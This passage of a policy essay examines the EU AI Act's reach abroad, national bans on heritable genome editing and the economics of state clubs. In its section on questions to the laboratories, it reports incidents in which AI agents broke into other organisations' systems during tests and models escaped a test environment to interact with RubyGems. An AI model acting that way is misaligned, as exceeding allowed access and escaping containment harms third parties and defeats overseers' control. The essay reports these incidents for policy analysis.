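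The last condition, which Bradford says is the most important to her analysis, is that the company must find it too costly or difficult to make different versions for different markets. The technology may make separate versions hard to produce, or economies of scale may make them expensive. A company may also want one global brand, or fear telling some customers that it protects them less than it protects Europeans. Frontier AI meets this condition only in part. Training is so expensive that a developer normally sells one model worldwide, but it can switch a filter or feature on and off by country at little cost.

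An invented example shows how much the outcome depends on the rule. Suppose a developer earns a profit of €3 billion a year in Europe and €17 billion elsewhere, so leaving Europe would cost it €3 billion annually. The costs below are also in billions of euros.

| Rule | Obey only in Europe | Obey everywhere | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated images | 0.02 | 0.15 | Label them only in Europe |
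| Test each model for dangerous abilities | 0.1 | 0.1 | Test the one model it sells everywhere |
| Wait six months before release | 1.5 | 10 | Release in Europe six months late |
| Train a less capable model | 4 | 5 | Leave Europe |

The testing requirement spreads to other countries because the developer pays for the test only once per model, but the waiting period does not spread. A limit on capability drives the developer out of the market. The Brussels effect therefore works much better for rules on testing, documentation and security than for rules that slow AI down, which many people who fear superintelligence want.

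In human enhancement, the effect should be strongest for devices. EU medical device law already covers some brain stimulation equipment that has no medical purpose, and a manufacturer may prefer to make one approved design for all markets rather than run two production lines. The effect should be weaker for procedures, because customers can travel to clinics abroad.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. A provider based outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative inside it.

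All providers must document their models, publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale dangers, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Act calls these "models with systemic risk" and presumes that a model is one if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Their providers must report serious incidents, protect the model from cyberattack and run adversarial tests, which are organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse it. Openly licensed models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they have systemic risk, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

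A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign the code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta must still obey the Act and prove its compliance another way.

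Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, under the European Commission's *Article 92*, evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code. It can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion. A developer that expects to earn much more by releasing early might treat the fine as a cost of business, so the power to remove a model from the market is probably the stronger threat.

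The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not postpone these powers. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were moved to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, starting on 2 December 2026. Separately, the original Act gives developers until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

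### Questions to the laboratories

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. In one set, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Chinese companies also received requests, according to Arab48, so the Commission is at least seeking information from companies in both great powers.

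OpenAI and Anthropic had more to explain, because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Euronews, that both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. On 6 November the office asked both companies how many further incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) notes that OpenAI had also failed to report a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes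 software.

Virkkunen said that formal investigations could follow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which campaigners and researchers urge the Commission to go further, moving from evaluations to fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check what companies declare about compute and test results. This matters more than another round of questions, because a regulator that depends on answers from a developer in San Francisco may never discover what the developer left out.

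### American states and China

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million. Those larger developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. Its leverage comes mainly from having several of the leading companies there, while a Chinese developer with no office or assets in California could ignore a fine.

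New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state. A company outside New York can therefore fall under it by serving New Yorkers. Illinois's older biometric privacy law has already led to nationwide limits on one company's business. Civil liberties groups used it to sue Clearview AI, a New York company that had collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies across the United States. It also agreed to stop serving police in Illinois for five years, but not in other states.

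China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including from abroad. If a foreign service breaks them, the authorities can have it blocked. Services that can shape public opinion need a security assessment, and China reviews AI before deployment to control what it generates. MacCarthy writes that China has approved no American models. Beijing can therefore keep OpenAI out, but it has little power to change what OpenAI builds because the company has no lawful sales in China to lose. Bradford similarly argued in 2021 that China would have to open its markets to foreign companies before it could gain influence in the European way.

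### What companies have changed

The best evidence for a worldwide effect comes from privacy law. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) led companies to change products in several countries outside the EU. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the regulation's main rights to consumers everywhere. Facebook did the opposite and moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish company to contracts under American law.

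At least one national regulator has probably affected an AI product worldwide. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and within a month OpenAI gave users worldwide a setting to keep their conversations out of training. OpenAI may have already planned the setting, but the timing suggests that Italy's block at least sped up its release.

Most claims about the AI Act's own influence abroad are still predictions. Siegmann and Anderljung argued in 2022, when the Act was still a proposal, that foreign companies and governments would probably follow parts of it, and that the EU would have more influence than the US or China. American companies have since signed the Code of Practice, but several had published safety frameworks before it existed, so their signatures do not show that the EU changed their conduct. Nobody has yet documented a developer training a frontier model differently,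 or delaying its worldwide release, because of the Act. Enforcement began only four months ago, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence against the prediction, but there is no reason yet to rely on it.

### Where the law stops

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope* shows. But the Commission told Soares that duties apply from the start of a model's large pretraining run until its retirement. A spokesman said the Commission can act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say the law does not cover testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that whether it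 applies to unreleased models is an open question.

The Commission's reading is most convincing for a model that its developer later sells in Europe, because the duty to manage risk can then cover how the developer built it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, some internal uses also count, such as when a model is essential to a service for customers. The reading is harder to apply to a model that a company keeps to itself and uses only to design its successor. Such a model could speed up the race more than any chatbot. California's law at least requires large developers to tell the state about the risks of using models this way.

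The Act also excludes military and national security uses, as DATUREX's *Art. 2 AI Act* notes. European customers have little leverage over such uses, since armies do not depend on selling to them.

Companies can avoid a rule by withholding a product. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU, complaining of unpredictable regulation. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones, citing competition law. Privacy or competition rules mattered more than the AI Act in both cases, but a developer could respond to the Act the same way. Withholding a model from the EU would not stop someone elsewhere from using it to attack a European hospital.

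Open-weight models create another gap. The Act's duties for importers and distributors apply to AI systems but not to general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. A site that only hosts a foreign model therefore does not have a distributor's duties, and the Commission has to pursue the developer. Even if the developer agrees to a recall, it cannot retrieve copies that other people have downloaded.

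The remaining limit is political, and the EU's dependence on Washington was clear when it tried to test Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model. After American export control orders, the EU waited months for access, according to an AFP story in The New Indian Express. An EU official told AFP that this could happen again, and admitted that the EU may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. Donald Trump had already threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under its competition rules. American states face similar pressure, since a presidential order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, Risse uses the term "Brussels paradox" for Europe's situation, in which the jurisdiction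 with the most thoughtful rules has the least power over the technology. That seems too pessimistic about testing and security, where one set of rules can improve a model for everyone, but largely right about training.

### A certificate for foreign open models

MacCarthy proposes regulating Chinese open-weight developers through the American businesses that host their models. A neutral body would set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and authorised auditors would test models against them. Cloud providers and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face could host a foreign open model only if it had passed. The United States could enforce this rule without Beijing's agreement and without fining Chinese companies.

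The developers would have a commercial reason to cooperate. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many models. A laboratory that wants those customers might accept a test, much as a foreign carmaker accepts a crash test. Washington could start with a few hosts and the most capable models, which would be far easier than certifying whole countries.

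But the test has to come before anyone publishes the weights. If a laboratory posts its model on a Chinese site and then applies for an American certificate, a failed test comes too late to stop the release. Hosts could refuse models already published elsewhere without testing, which would discourage early publication but not prevent it.

A model that refuses to help with a bioweapon may stop refusing after cheap retraining, so auditors would have to test what it can do without its safeguards. Hosts would also have trouble with modified copies. They can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but changing a single number in the model changes the fingerprint.

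The certificate would also affect ordinary businesses much more than criminals. If it stopped 99% of American companies from using a dangerous model, there would be fewer accidents and less careless use, but a terrorist group needs only one copy and can get it from a site abroad. And if only foreign models needed certificates, Beijing could reasonably call the requirement protectionist and impose a similar one on American models. MacCarthy wants the testing to cover all models, and American hosts should have to apply the same standard to American open models.

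With those changes, the proposal is worth trying for the most capable open models. It would give a Chinese laboratory a good reason to test its model before release, though it could do little about a laboratory that published the weights anyway.

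## Parallel national bans without a treaty: heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing is the clearest case of many countries separately restricting the same technology. Dozens of governments have banned it, although no worldwide treaty requires them to. The United States and China both restrict it without any agreement between them to do so.

Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, made the broadest count of national policies. They searched for laws, regulations, guidelines, professional codes and treaties in 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. Seventy-five of the 96 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and no country expressly permitted it. Countries differed much more over laboratory work on embryos that nobody will implant. Twenty-three prohibited it, 11 expressly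 permitted it, and most had no policy. The count has aged fairly well, since Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, still gives a figure of 70 countries, the same as the survey's number of bans without exceptions.

The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* stresses that the 75 countries with bans make up 96% of the 78 with any policy on heritable editing. They also make up 71% of the countries surveyed and less than 40% of all countries. The centre is an advocacy group and two of its staff worked on the survey, so its choice of the highest figure is unsurprising. But the 75 include the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Britain, France and Germany, and probably contain most of the laboratories that could do such editing.

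The bans vary in strength. Japan and India rely on guidelines, while in Belarus the researchers inferred a ban from a wider prohibition on using embryos for research. When a critic objected to the survey, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn replied in *Response to Levrier re* (2021) that they had classified the texts and had not tried to predict how courts would rule.

South Africa's health law forbids manipulating the genetic material of embryos for reproductive cloning. It defines such cloning as manipulating genetic material "in order to achieve the reproduction of a human being", which seems broad enough to cover an edited baby. The survey's *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6* quote the clause and leave South Africa unclassified. In 2024 new national research ethics guidelines listed conditions for research on heritable editing, and Françoise Baylis and Katie Hasson, who co-wrote the survey,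 warned that South Africa was becoming the first country to allow it. Guidelines cannot override a statute, so the dispute is about what the older law means.

### How the bans work

In many countries the penalty for heritable genome editing is prison. The maximum is three years in Switzerland, five in Germany and fifteen in Greece, according to Baylis and colleagues. In Britain, fertility clinics may not implant an embryo whose nuclear or mitochondrial DNA has been altered. Parliament made one exception in 2015, for a technique that replaces faulty mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy and carry a little DNA. The regulator must approve each patient. A national ban can therefore allow one medical use without allowing all the others.

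Twenty-nine European countries also belong to the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 treaty on human rights and biomedicine. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if they do not aim to alter the genome of descendants. *Genome Editing in Human Gametes and Embryos* connects this rule to the precautionary principle, by which a government may have to act against a possible harm before scientists are certain of it. Germany and Britain never signed the convention but ban edited babies anyway, so the treaty cannot be the main reason European countries agree on a ban.

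In the United States, no federal statute makes it a crime to implant an edited embryo. Congress instead blocks such trials through a clause that it has added, for about a decade, to the annual law that funds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must clear trials of new drugs and biological products. In the version that Baylis and colleagues reproduce, the FDA may not spend money even to acknowledge an application for a trial that involves an embryo with a heritable modification, and must treat the application as never received. A trial may normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives an application, unless the agency objects, but for these applications the 30 days never start. The clause does not prevent privately funded laboratory work.

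The clause also expires with the funding law, and even a 97% chance of renewal each year would give it only about a 74% chance of lasting ten years. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reported that Sanford Bishop, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, left the clause out of his 2019 draft, then agreed to restore it as a safeguard until the committees that set policy took up the question. Congress has still not passed a permanent law. The House bill for fiscal 2027 keeps the clause, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Agriculture, Rural Development, Food and Drug*. But the current stopgap funding ends on 11 December 2026, and Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) notes that if the final bills slip into 2027, the incoming Democratic majorities may revisit such policy clauses.

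Scientific institutions also discourage heritable editing. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that the Broad Institute in Massachusetts licenses two of the most precise editing methods, and that its written licences prohibit changes to the human germline, the cells that pass DNA to descendants. Nonprofit and government laboratories don't need a written licence for internal research, so the prohibition mainly restrains companies. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many journals and funders follow, holds that scientists should not currently attempt heritable editing. Anyone who does risks losing grants and colleagues as well as breaking the law.

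### He Jiankui

In 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, carried out heritable genome editing anyway. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, and offered them in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a laboratory fertilises eggs and a doctor places an embryo in the womb. The editing was meant to make the children resistant to HIV in later life. This is closer to enhancement than to curing a disease, because washing the sperm already prevents the father from passing on the virus.

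His team injected the fertilised eggs with CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable the gene CCR5. Most strains of HIV need the protein it makes to enter a cell. The team tested a few cells from each embryo and then implanted two embryos in one of the women, who gave birth to twin girls that autumn. The edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people, and only one twin appeared to have changes in both copies of the gene. Nobody knew whether either girl was resistant to HIV. Reporters broke the story in November, just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong, where He defended his work. A second couple later had a third edited child.

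China's 2003 principles for embryonic stem cell research already prohibited implanting genetically modified embryos, but they were only guidelines. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* observes that guidelines are harder to enforce than laws and easier to amend. Ethical review also failed to stop the project, because He Jiankui's team forged an approval document. The team also sent other people to take blood tests in place of the fathers, since Chinese rules barred men with HIV from assisted reproduction. Several foreign scientists knew about the project, and some had urged He Jiankui not to go ahead, but none of them raised concerns publicly.

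In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a framework for governing human genome editing that included a confidential way to report such work. It was supposed to review progress after three years, but *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* found no published assessment by the end of 2025.

A court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice in December 2019, under a law intended for unqualified doctors. It sentenced him to three years in prison, the maximum for that offence unless a patient suffers grave harm, and fined him 3 million yuan, or about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China then made implanting an edited human embryo a crime in itself from March 2021, with up to three years in prison for serious cases and up to seven for especially serious ones.

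A great power tightened its own ban after a scandal, without inspectors or a treaty. But the earlier ban had not protected the three children. The case was also easy to detect, because He Jiankui wanted the credit and had prepared videos to announce the births. A clinic that only wanted to serve a few rich clients could keep its work secret for much longer.

### Companies looking for somewhere to work

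For years after the scandal, hardly anyone said openly they wanted to make edited babies. Then in 2025, reporters identified three American startups interested in doing so, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics in New York. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes how Origin takes stem cells from donated embryos that carry disease mutations and tests whether its editing tools can correct them. Tie hopes the data will persuade Congress to drop the FDA clause. She insists she is interested only in preventing disease.

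Some of her peers are more ambitious. Bootstrap Bio makes intelligence a key part of its pitch. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, the biologist Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, argued that parents can usually avoid serious genetic disease by choosing among their embryos, and showed a slide that read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". Berry also suggested implanting edited embryos abroad, and told the audience that this could probably happen in 12 to 24 months with enough money.

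According to Undark, Bootstrap Bio co-founder Chase Denecke suggested in a podcast that the company might run gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, a business zone on the Honduran island of Roatán with its own loose rules for clinical studies. Editing adults is very different from editing embryos, but the trials would give the company staff, facilities and a friendly regulator outside the United States. Minicircle has already sold an enhancement to customers in Próspera, a gene therapy that is supposed to build muscle and slow ageing. The FDA has not approved the therapy, and the American entrepreneur Bryan Johnson travelled to Próspera to take it. Honduras's supreme court ruled in 2024 that such zones are unconstitutional, but Próspera has stayed open.

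Preventive may have a better option in the United Arab Emirates. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the company was considering experiments there. The survey listed the country as one of five whose bans have exceptions, along with Belgium, Colombia, Italy and Panama. All five make some allowance for treatment, and the Emirati rule, as Baylis and colleagues quote it, forbids only "non-therapeutic" changes to eggs and sperm. Preventive says it aims to correct devastating genetic conditions, so it could claim to obey Emirati law while doing work that the FDA is not allowed to consider.

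Doctors have already used medical travel once to get around the American clause. In 2016 John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, announced the birth of a boy after mitochondrial replacement, which the clause also blocks. His team had prepared the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico. By the time the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique in 2017, the boy was more than a year old. R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist, told NPR she fears that "genome-editing tourism" will come next.

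Such travel could also become affordable. Lucas Harrington, a co-founder of Preventive, has estimated that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars, whereas gene therapies for patients often cost millions. Even so, a clinic that produced a hundred edited children a year would have very little effect on the human gene pool, since roughly 130 million children are born worldwide each year, though it would matter greatly to the families involved. Governments could deter some of this travel, although no decent government would refuse a child entry because of her genome. Australia makes it a crime to import a prohibited embryo, and in 2024 Italy extended its surrogacy ban to citizens who use a surrogate abroad.

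### What the newest editing methods can do

CRISPR-Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA, and the cell's repair can delete or scramble the DNA around the cut. Sometimes an embryo loses a whole chromosome. Base editing, a newer method, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Hunt reports two studies that tried it on donated human embryos. Kathy Niakan's team at Cambridge used it to study NANOG, a gene that helps form the first cells of the fetus and placenta, and published the work in June 2026. Dieter Egli's team at Columbia edited newly fertilised eggs, changing either a gene that regulates cholesterol or one for fetal haemoglobin.

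Both teams found that base editing reduced the likelihood of chromosome damage, but they also found unintended edits elsewhere in the genome. Some embryos were mosaics, in which only some cells had the intended change. Mosaicism is especially hard to detect because a laboratory can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If 20% of an embryo's cells lack the edit and the laboratory tests five at random, there is about a one in three chance (0.8⁵) that all five have the edit. The chance of missing the unedited cells may be higher in practice, since the tested cells usually come from the part of the embryo that becomes the placenta. Egli says that use in patients is still a long way off.

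Scientists might avoid mosaicism by editing stem cells, picking out a colony with the right change, and growing eggs or sperm from it. This has worked in mice but not yet in people. Most of the countries examined in *Comparative analysis of regulations and studies on stem cell therapies* also have laws or guidance against this route. The ethicist Laurie Zoloth points out that, however precise the method becomes, nobody can run a trial of a pregnancy without an actual pregnancy and a child.

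### A moratorium, and the doubts about it

After the He Jiankui scandal, a group of scientists and ethicists, including Eric Lander, two CRISPR pioneers, and Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 voluntary pause on recombinant DNA research, called in *Nature* for governments to declare a moratorium. Each government would promise not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use once it had given notice, discussed it internationally for about two years, and found broad support at home. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* notes that laboratory research and the treatment of existing patients would continue. Because each government would make its own promise, no state could veto the plan by staying out.

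In May 2025 the leaders of three gene and cell therapy societies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. They estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would "take much more than a decade", so the moratorium might end before that research is complete.

The best argument for waiting is that few people would lose by it. If one parent carries a single copy of a gene that causes disease whenever a child inherits it, each embryo has a 50% chance of not inheriting it. With four embryos, there is a 94% chance that at least one is free of the gene, and the parents can choose it. Embryo screening is useless only when every embryo must inherit the disease, for example when both parents have two faulty copies. According to Undark, a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders put the number of such births in the United States at fewer than a dozen a year. In a 2020 report, scientific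 academies estimated that up to 200 couples in India might be in this position because of beta thalassaemia, a blood disorder, as might thousands in sub-Saharan Africa because of sickle cell disease.

These figures leave out couples who produce few embryos. NPR interviewed Nicole Ezra, whose family carries a mutation that causes colorectal cancer. After several rounds of IVF, she and her husband had one healthy embryo, and the pregnancy ended in a miscarriage. They have since invested in Origin. The wait is a real hardship for them, although editing is not yet safe enough to offer them anything better.

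Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, question whether either a moratorium or ordinary national and international law is practical, and propose an "informed adaptive consensus" instead. There are good reasons for their doubts. A moratorium has no enforcement body, and the governments most willing to declare one have usually banned the practice already. A treaty takes years to negotiate, while the methods it would have to define change every few years. A national law does not reach a clinic abroad. If a pause has an end date, companies may also treat its expiry as permission.

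A ban can also prevent a country's regulators from considering new evidence. Nita Lowey, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee in 2019, complained that the FDA clause amounted to denying every application regardless of its merits. If Origin produced convincing safety data, the FDA could not accept an application based on it, and the company would have a reason to approach a less experienced regulator. Congress would do better to pass a permanent law that let the FDA examine the evidence but required a new vote before anyone started a pregnancy.

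Still, a scientific consensus is not enough by itself, even if scientists keep it up to date. Something close to one existed in 2018, and He Jiankui ignored it. The more useful lesson from Kaan and colleagues is that a prohibition needs a way to respond to new evidence. Britain's Parliament did this by making an exception for mitochondrial disease while keeping the general ban.

### Did the bans make the difference?

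Eight years after the twins, nobody has confirmed a birth from an edited embryo outside He's project. Supporters of the bans can reasonably count that as a success, but there might have been few births even without the bans. The technique was dangerous, and most parents who could afford it had a safer alternative.

The countries without bans help to separate these explanations. The survey found no clear prohibition in 31 of its 106 countries, so national law cannot explain why no clinic in those countries has announced an edited baby either. Many of them lack the necessary laboratories, but a determined company could have brought in equipment and staff, as fertility businesses have done for other procedures. Danger, low demand and the disapproval of other scientists probably explain much of the absence.

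Rules and disapproval also seem to have stopped people who wanted to proceed. Denis Rebrikov, a biologist in Moscow, announced in 2019 that he hoped to implant edited embryos, and later offered to help deaf couples have hearing children. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and he has not reported a pregnancy. Origin's hope of changing the American clause also suggests that the clause restricts the company. The bans have probably delayed some attempts and pushed others towards places like the Emirates, while the state of the science has kept the total small.

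No great power has yet had to give up much to keep its ban, and in this the bans resemble Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. An edited embryo takes about twenty years to become a soldier or an engineer, and the edit may not help at all, so neither the United States nor China loses anything this decade by waiting. A ban on training frontier AI would be much harder to keep, because frontier AI already earns billions of dollars and has obvious military uses.

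The bans will be harder to maintain if editing becomes safe. *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing* (2021) finds that all nations agree heritable editing should not go ahead now, but predicts that they will diverge if it proves safe and effective. The first approved trial might well be for a disease such as beta thalassaemia, in a country where many couples carry it. If the trial produced healthy children and grateful parents, other governments would find it difficult to condemn. They would then have to decide whether to keep their bans, allow the same treatment at home, or let their citizens travel for it.

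## Agreements among some states: clubs and middle powers

Dozens of governments have banned gene-edited babies without promising one another anything, and so far they have given up little by doing so. When restraint means giving up more, each government wants to know that others are holding back too. An agreement can give some of them that assurance even if the great powers don't join. The most likely members are middle powers such as Japan, South Korea, Canada and the larger European countries, which have advanced industries but cannot match the United States or China in AI.

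Agreements among some states face the difficulty that a safer world benefits every country, including those that did nothing to make it safer. Economists call a state a free rider when it enjoys such a benefit without sharing the cost. Suppose ten states can each comply with a safety rule at a cost of 4, and each state that complies gives all ten, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all comply, each receives 10 at a cost of 4, a net gain of 6. But a state that drops out saves 4 and loses only the 1 that came from its own compliance, so it ends up 3 better off. This is true however many others comply, so the states are in a ten-player prisoner's dilemma.

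### Why partial agreements stay small or ask for little

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models to study treaties that no outside authority enforces. In one, countries settle the membership and the terms together. In the other, they face the same choice repeatedly and can punish cheats only in ways they would not later prefer to renegotiate. Barrett found in both models that when many countries share a resource, agreements improve little on what the countries would do separately.

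A variation on the example, in which each state chooses how much safety work to do, shows why. Each unit of work gives every one of the ten states a benefit of 1, but the cost to the state doing the work rises with the square of the amount, so one unit costs 0.5, two cost 2 and three cost 4.5. A state acting alone stops at one unit. States in a group count the benefits to one another, so each does two units in a group of two, three in a group of three, and so on. States outside the group still do one unit each.

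| Members of the group | What a member gets by staying | What it gets by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

A group of two states holds together, and in a group of three each member is indifferent between staying and leaving. In a group of four, a member does better by leaving, because the other three would still do three units each and it could go back to doing one. If every state joined, each would get 50, more than five times the 9.5 it gets when all act alone, but a member would also gain more by leaving this full agreement than by leaving any smaller one.

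In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) reaches the same result for ten identical countries that share a climate. They form five pairs, and the average carbon price rises to only a fifth of the efficient level. He calls this the "small coalition paradox". Most large agreements require little that members would not have done anyway. According to Nordhaus, Barrett later reviewed existing treaties and found very few that made countries invest much more than they would have alone. The successful ones used penalties from outside the treaty's own subject, such as limits on trade.

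AI is easier to govern than the climate in one respect, because only a few countries could train a frontier model, but those few include the two great powers that have not agreed on common rules.

### How a penalty changes the choice

A club is a group of states that accept shared rules and withhold some benefit from states that do not. In the first example a state gains 3 by staying out, so the club holds together only if an outsider loses at least 3 by being excluded. A medium-sized exporter might lose 5 if the members closed their markets to it, and would join. A great power with a large market of its own might lose only 1, so it would stay out and be 2 better off than if it had joined. Each of the nine members would then receive 9 and give up 4, for a net gain of 5. They gain this much only because the example assumes that every state's compliance matters equally. If the absent great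 power causes most of the danger, each member could give up 4 and get very little in return.

The club also has to be big enough for exclusion to hurt outsiders. If an outsider loses 0.5 for each member's market it cannot access, it takes at least six members to impose the necessary loss of 3. A group of three or four needs some other reason to stay together, or a clause that postpones everyone's duties until enough states have signed.

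Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of climate policy with 15 regions. Members adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. He combined four carbon prices with 11 tariff rates, from zero to 10%. With no tariff, no region joined. When the carbon price was $25 a ton, a tariff of 3% or more was enough to achieve all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50 a tariff of 5% achieved nearly all of them. At $100 even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region, because cutting emissions was so expensive that many preferred to pay the tariff.

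His figures for the United States assume that the other rich countries have already joined at $25 a ton. Without a tariff, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off. With a 4% tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off, partly because it would gain from taxing imports from the remaining outsiders.

These results depend on Nordhaus's assumption that outsiders don't retaliate. He proposes amending trade law to forbid retaliation, but a great power might ignore such a law. In 2025 China answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers in many countries need. Even without retaliation, China joined the club in only 63% of the model versions that had a tariff, and the United States in 70%, compared with 88% for Canada.

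The Montreal Protocol of 1987 provides some evidence from outside the model. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and it required members to stop trading those chemicals with countries that had not joined. Every UN member state has since ratified it. But the United States backed the treaty from the start, and chemical companies were already developing substitutes. A club for frontier AI would probably start without the United States, and nobody has a substitute for the technology.

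Sport already has something like a club for governing human enhancement. The World Anti-Doping Agency checks whether each country's anti-doping body follows a shared code, and a country whose body fails can lose the right to host championships. After Russia's state-run doping scheme, Russian athletes had to compete without their flag or anthem at the Olympics in 2021 and 2022. Exclusion is a serious penalty in sport because no other event can replace the Olympics. A club of states has no comparable event from which to exclude a country that enhances its soldiers. It would also have little to withhold from a country whose clinics edit embryos, since those clinics need only patients who can travel to them.

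### Certifying countries

The AI agreements that exist have no penalties for outsiders, and the proposals with penalties have no members yet.

| | Members | Main duties | Penalty for outsiders | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | Any country that meets the standard | License frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres | Loss of trade in AI products and chips | Proposed in 2023 |
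| Middle-power treaty against superintelligence | States with at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population | Stop dangerous research and punish violations together | Export controls, rising to economic isolation | Proposed in 2025 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States at its launch | None that bind; joint tests and shared methods | None | Active since November 2024 |
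| Council of Europe convention on AI | Signatories include the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | None | Open for signature since September 2024; not in force at the end of 2025 |

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check that each country's regulator enforces a minimum standard. Private developers and national regulators would stay in place, unlike under proposals for an international monopoly on the most advanced AI.

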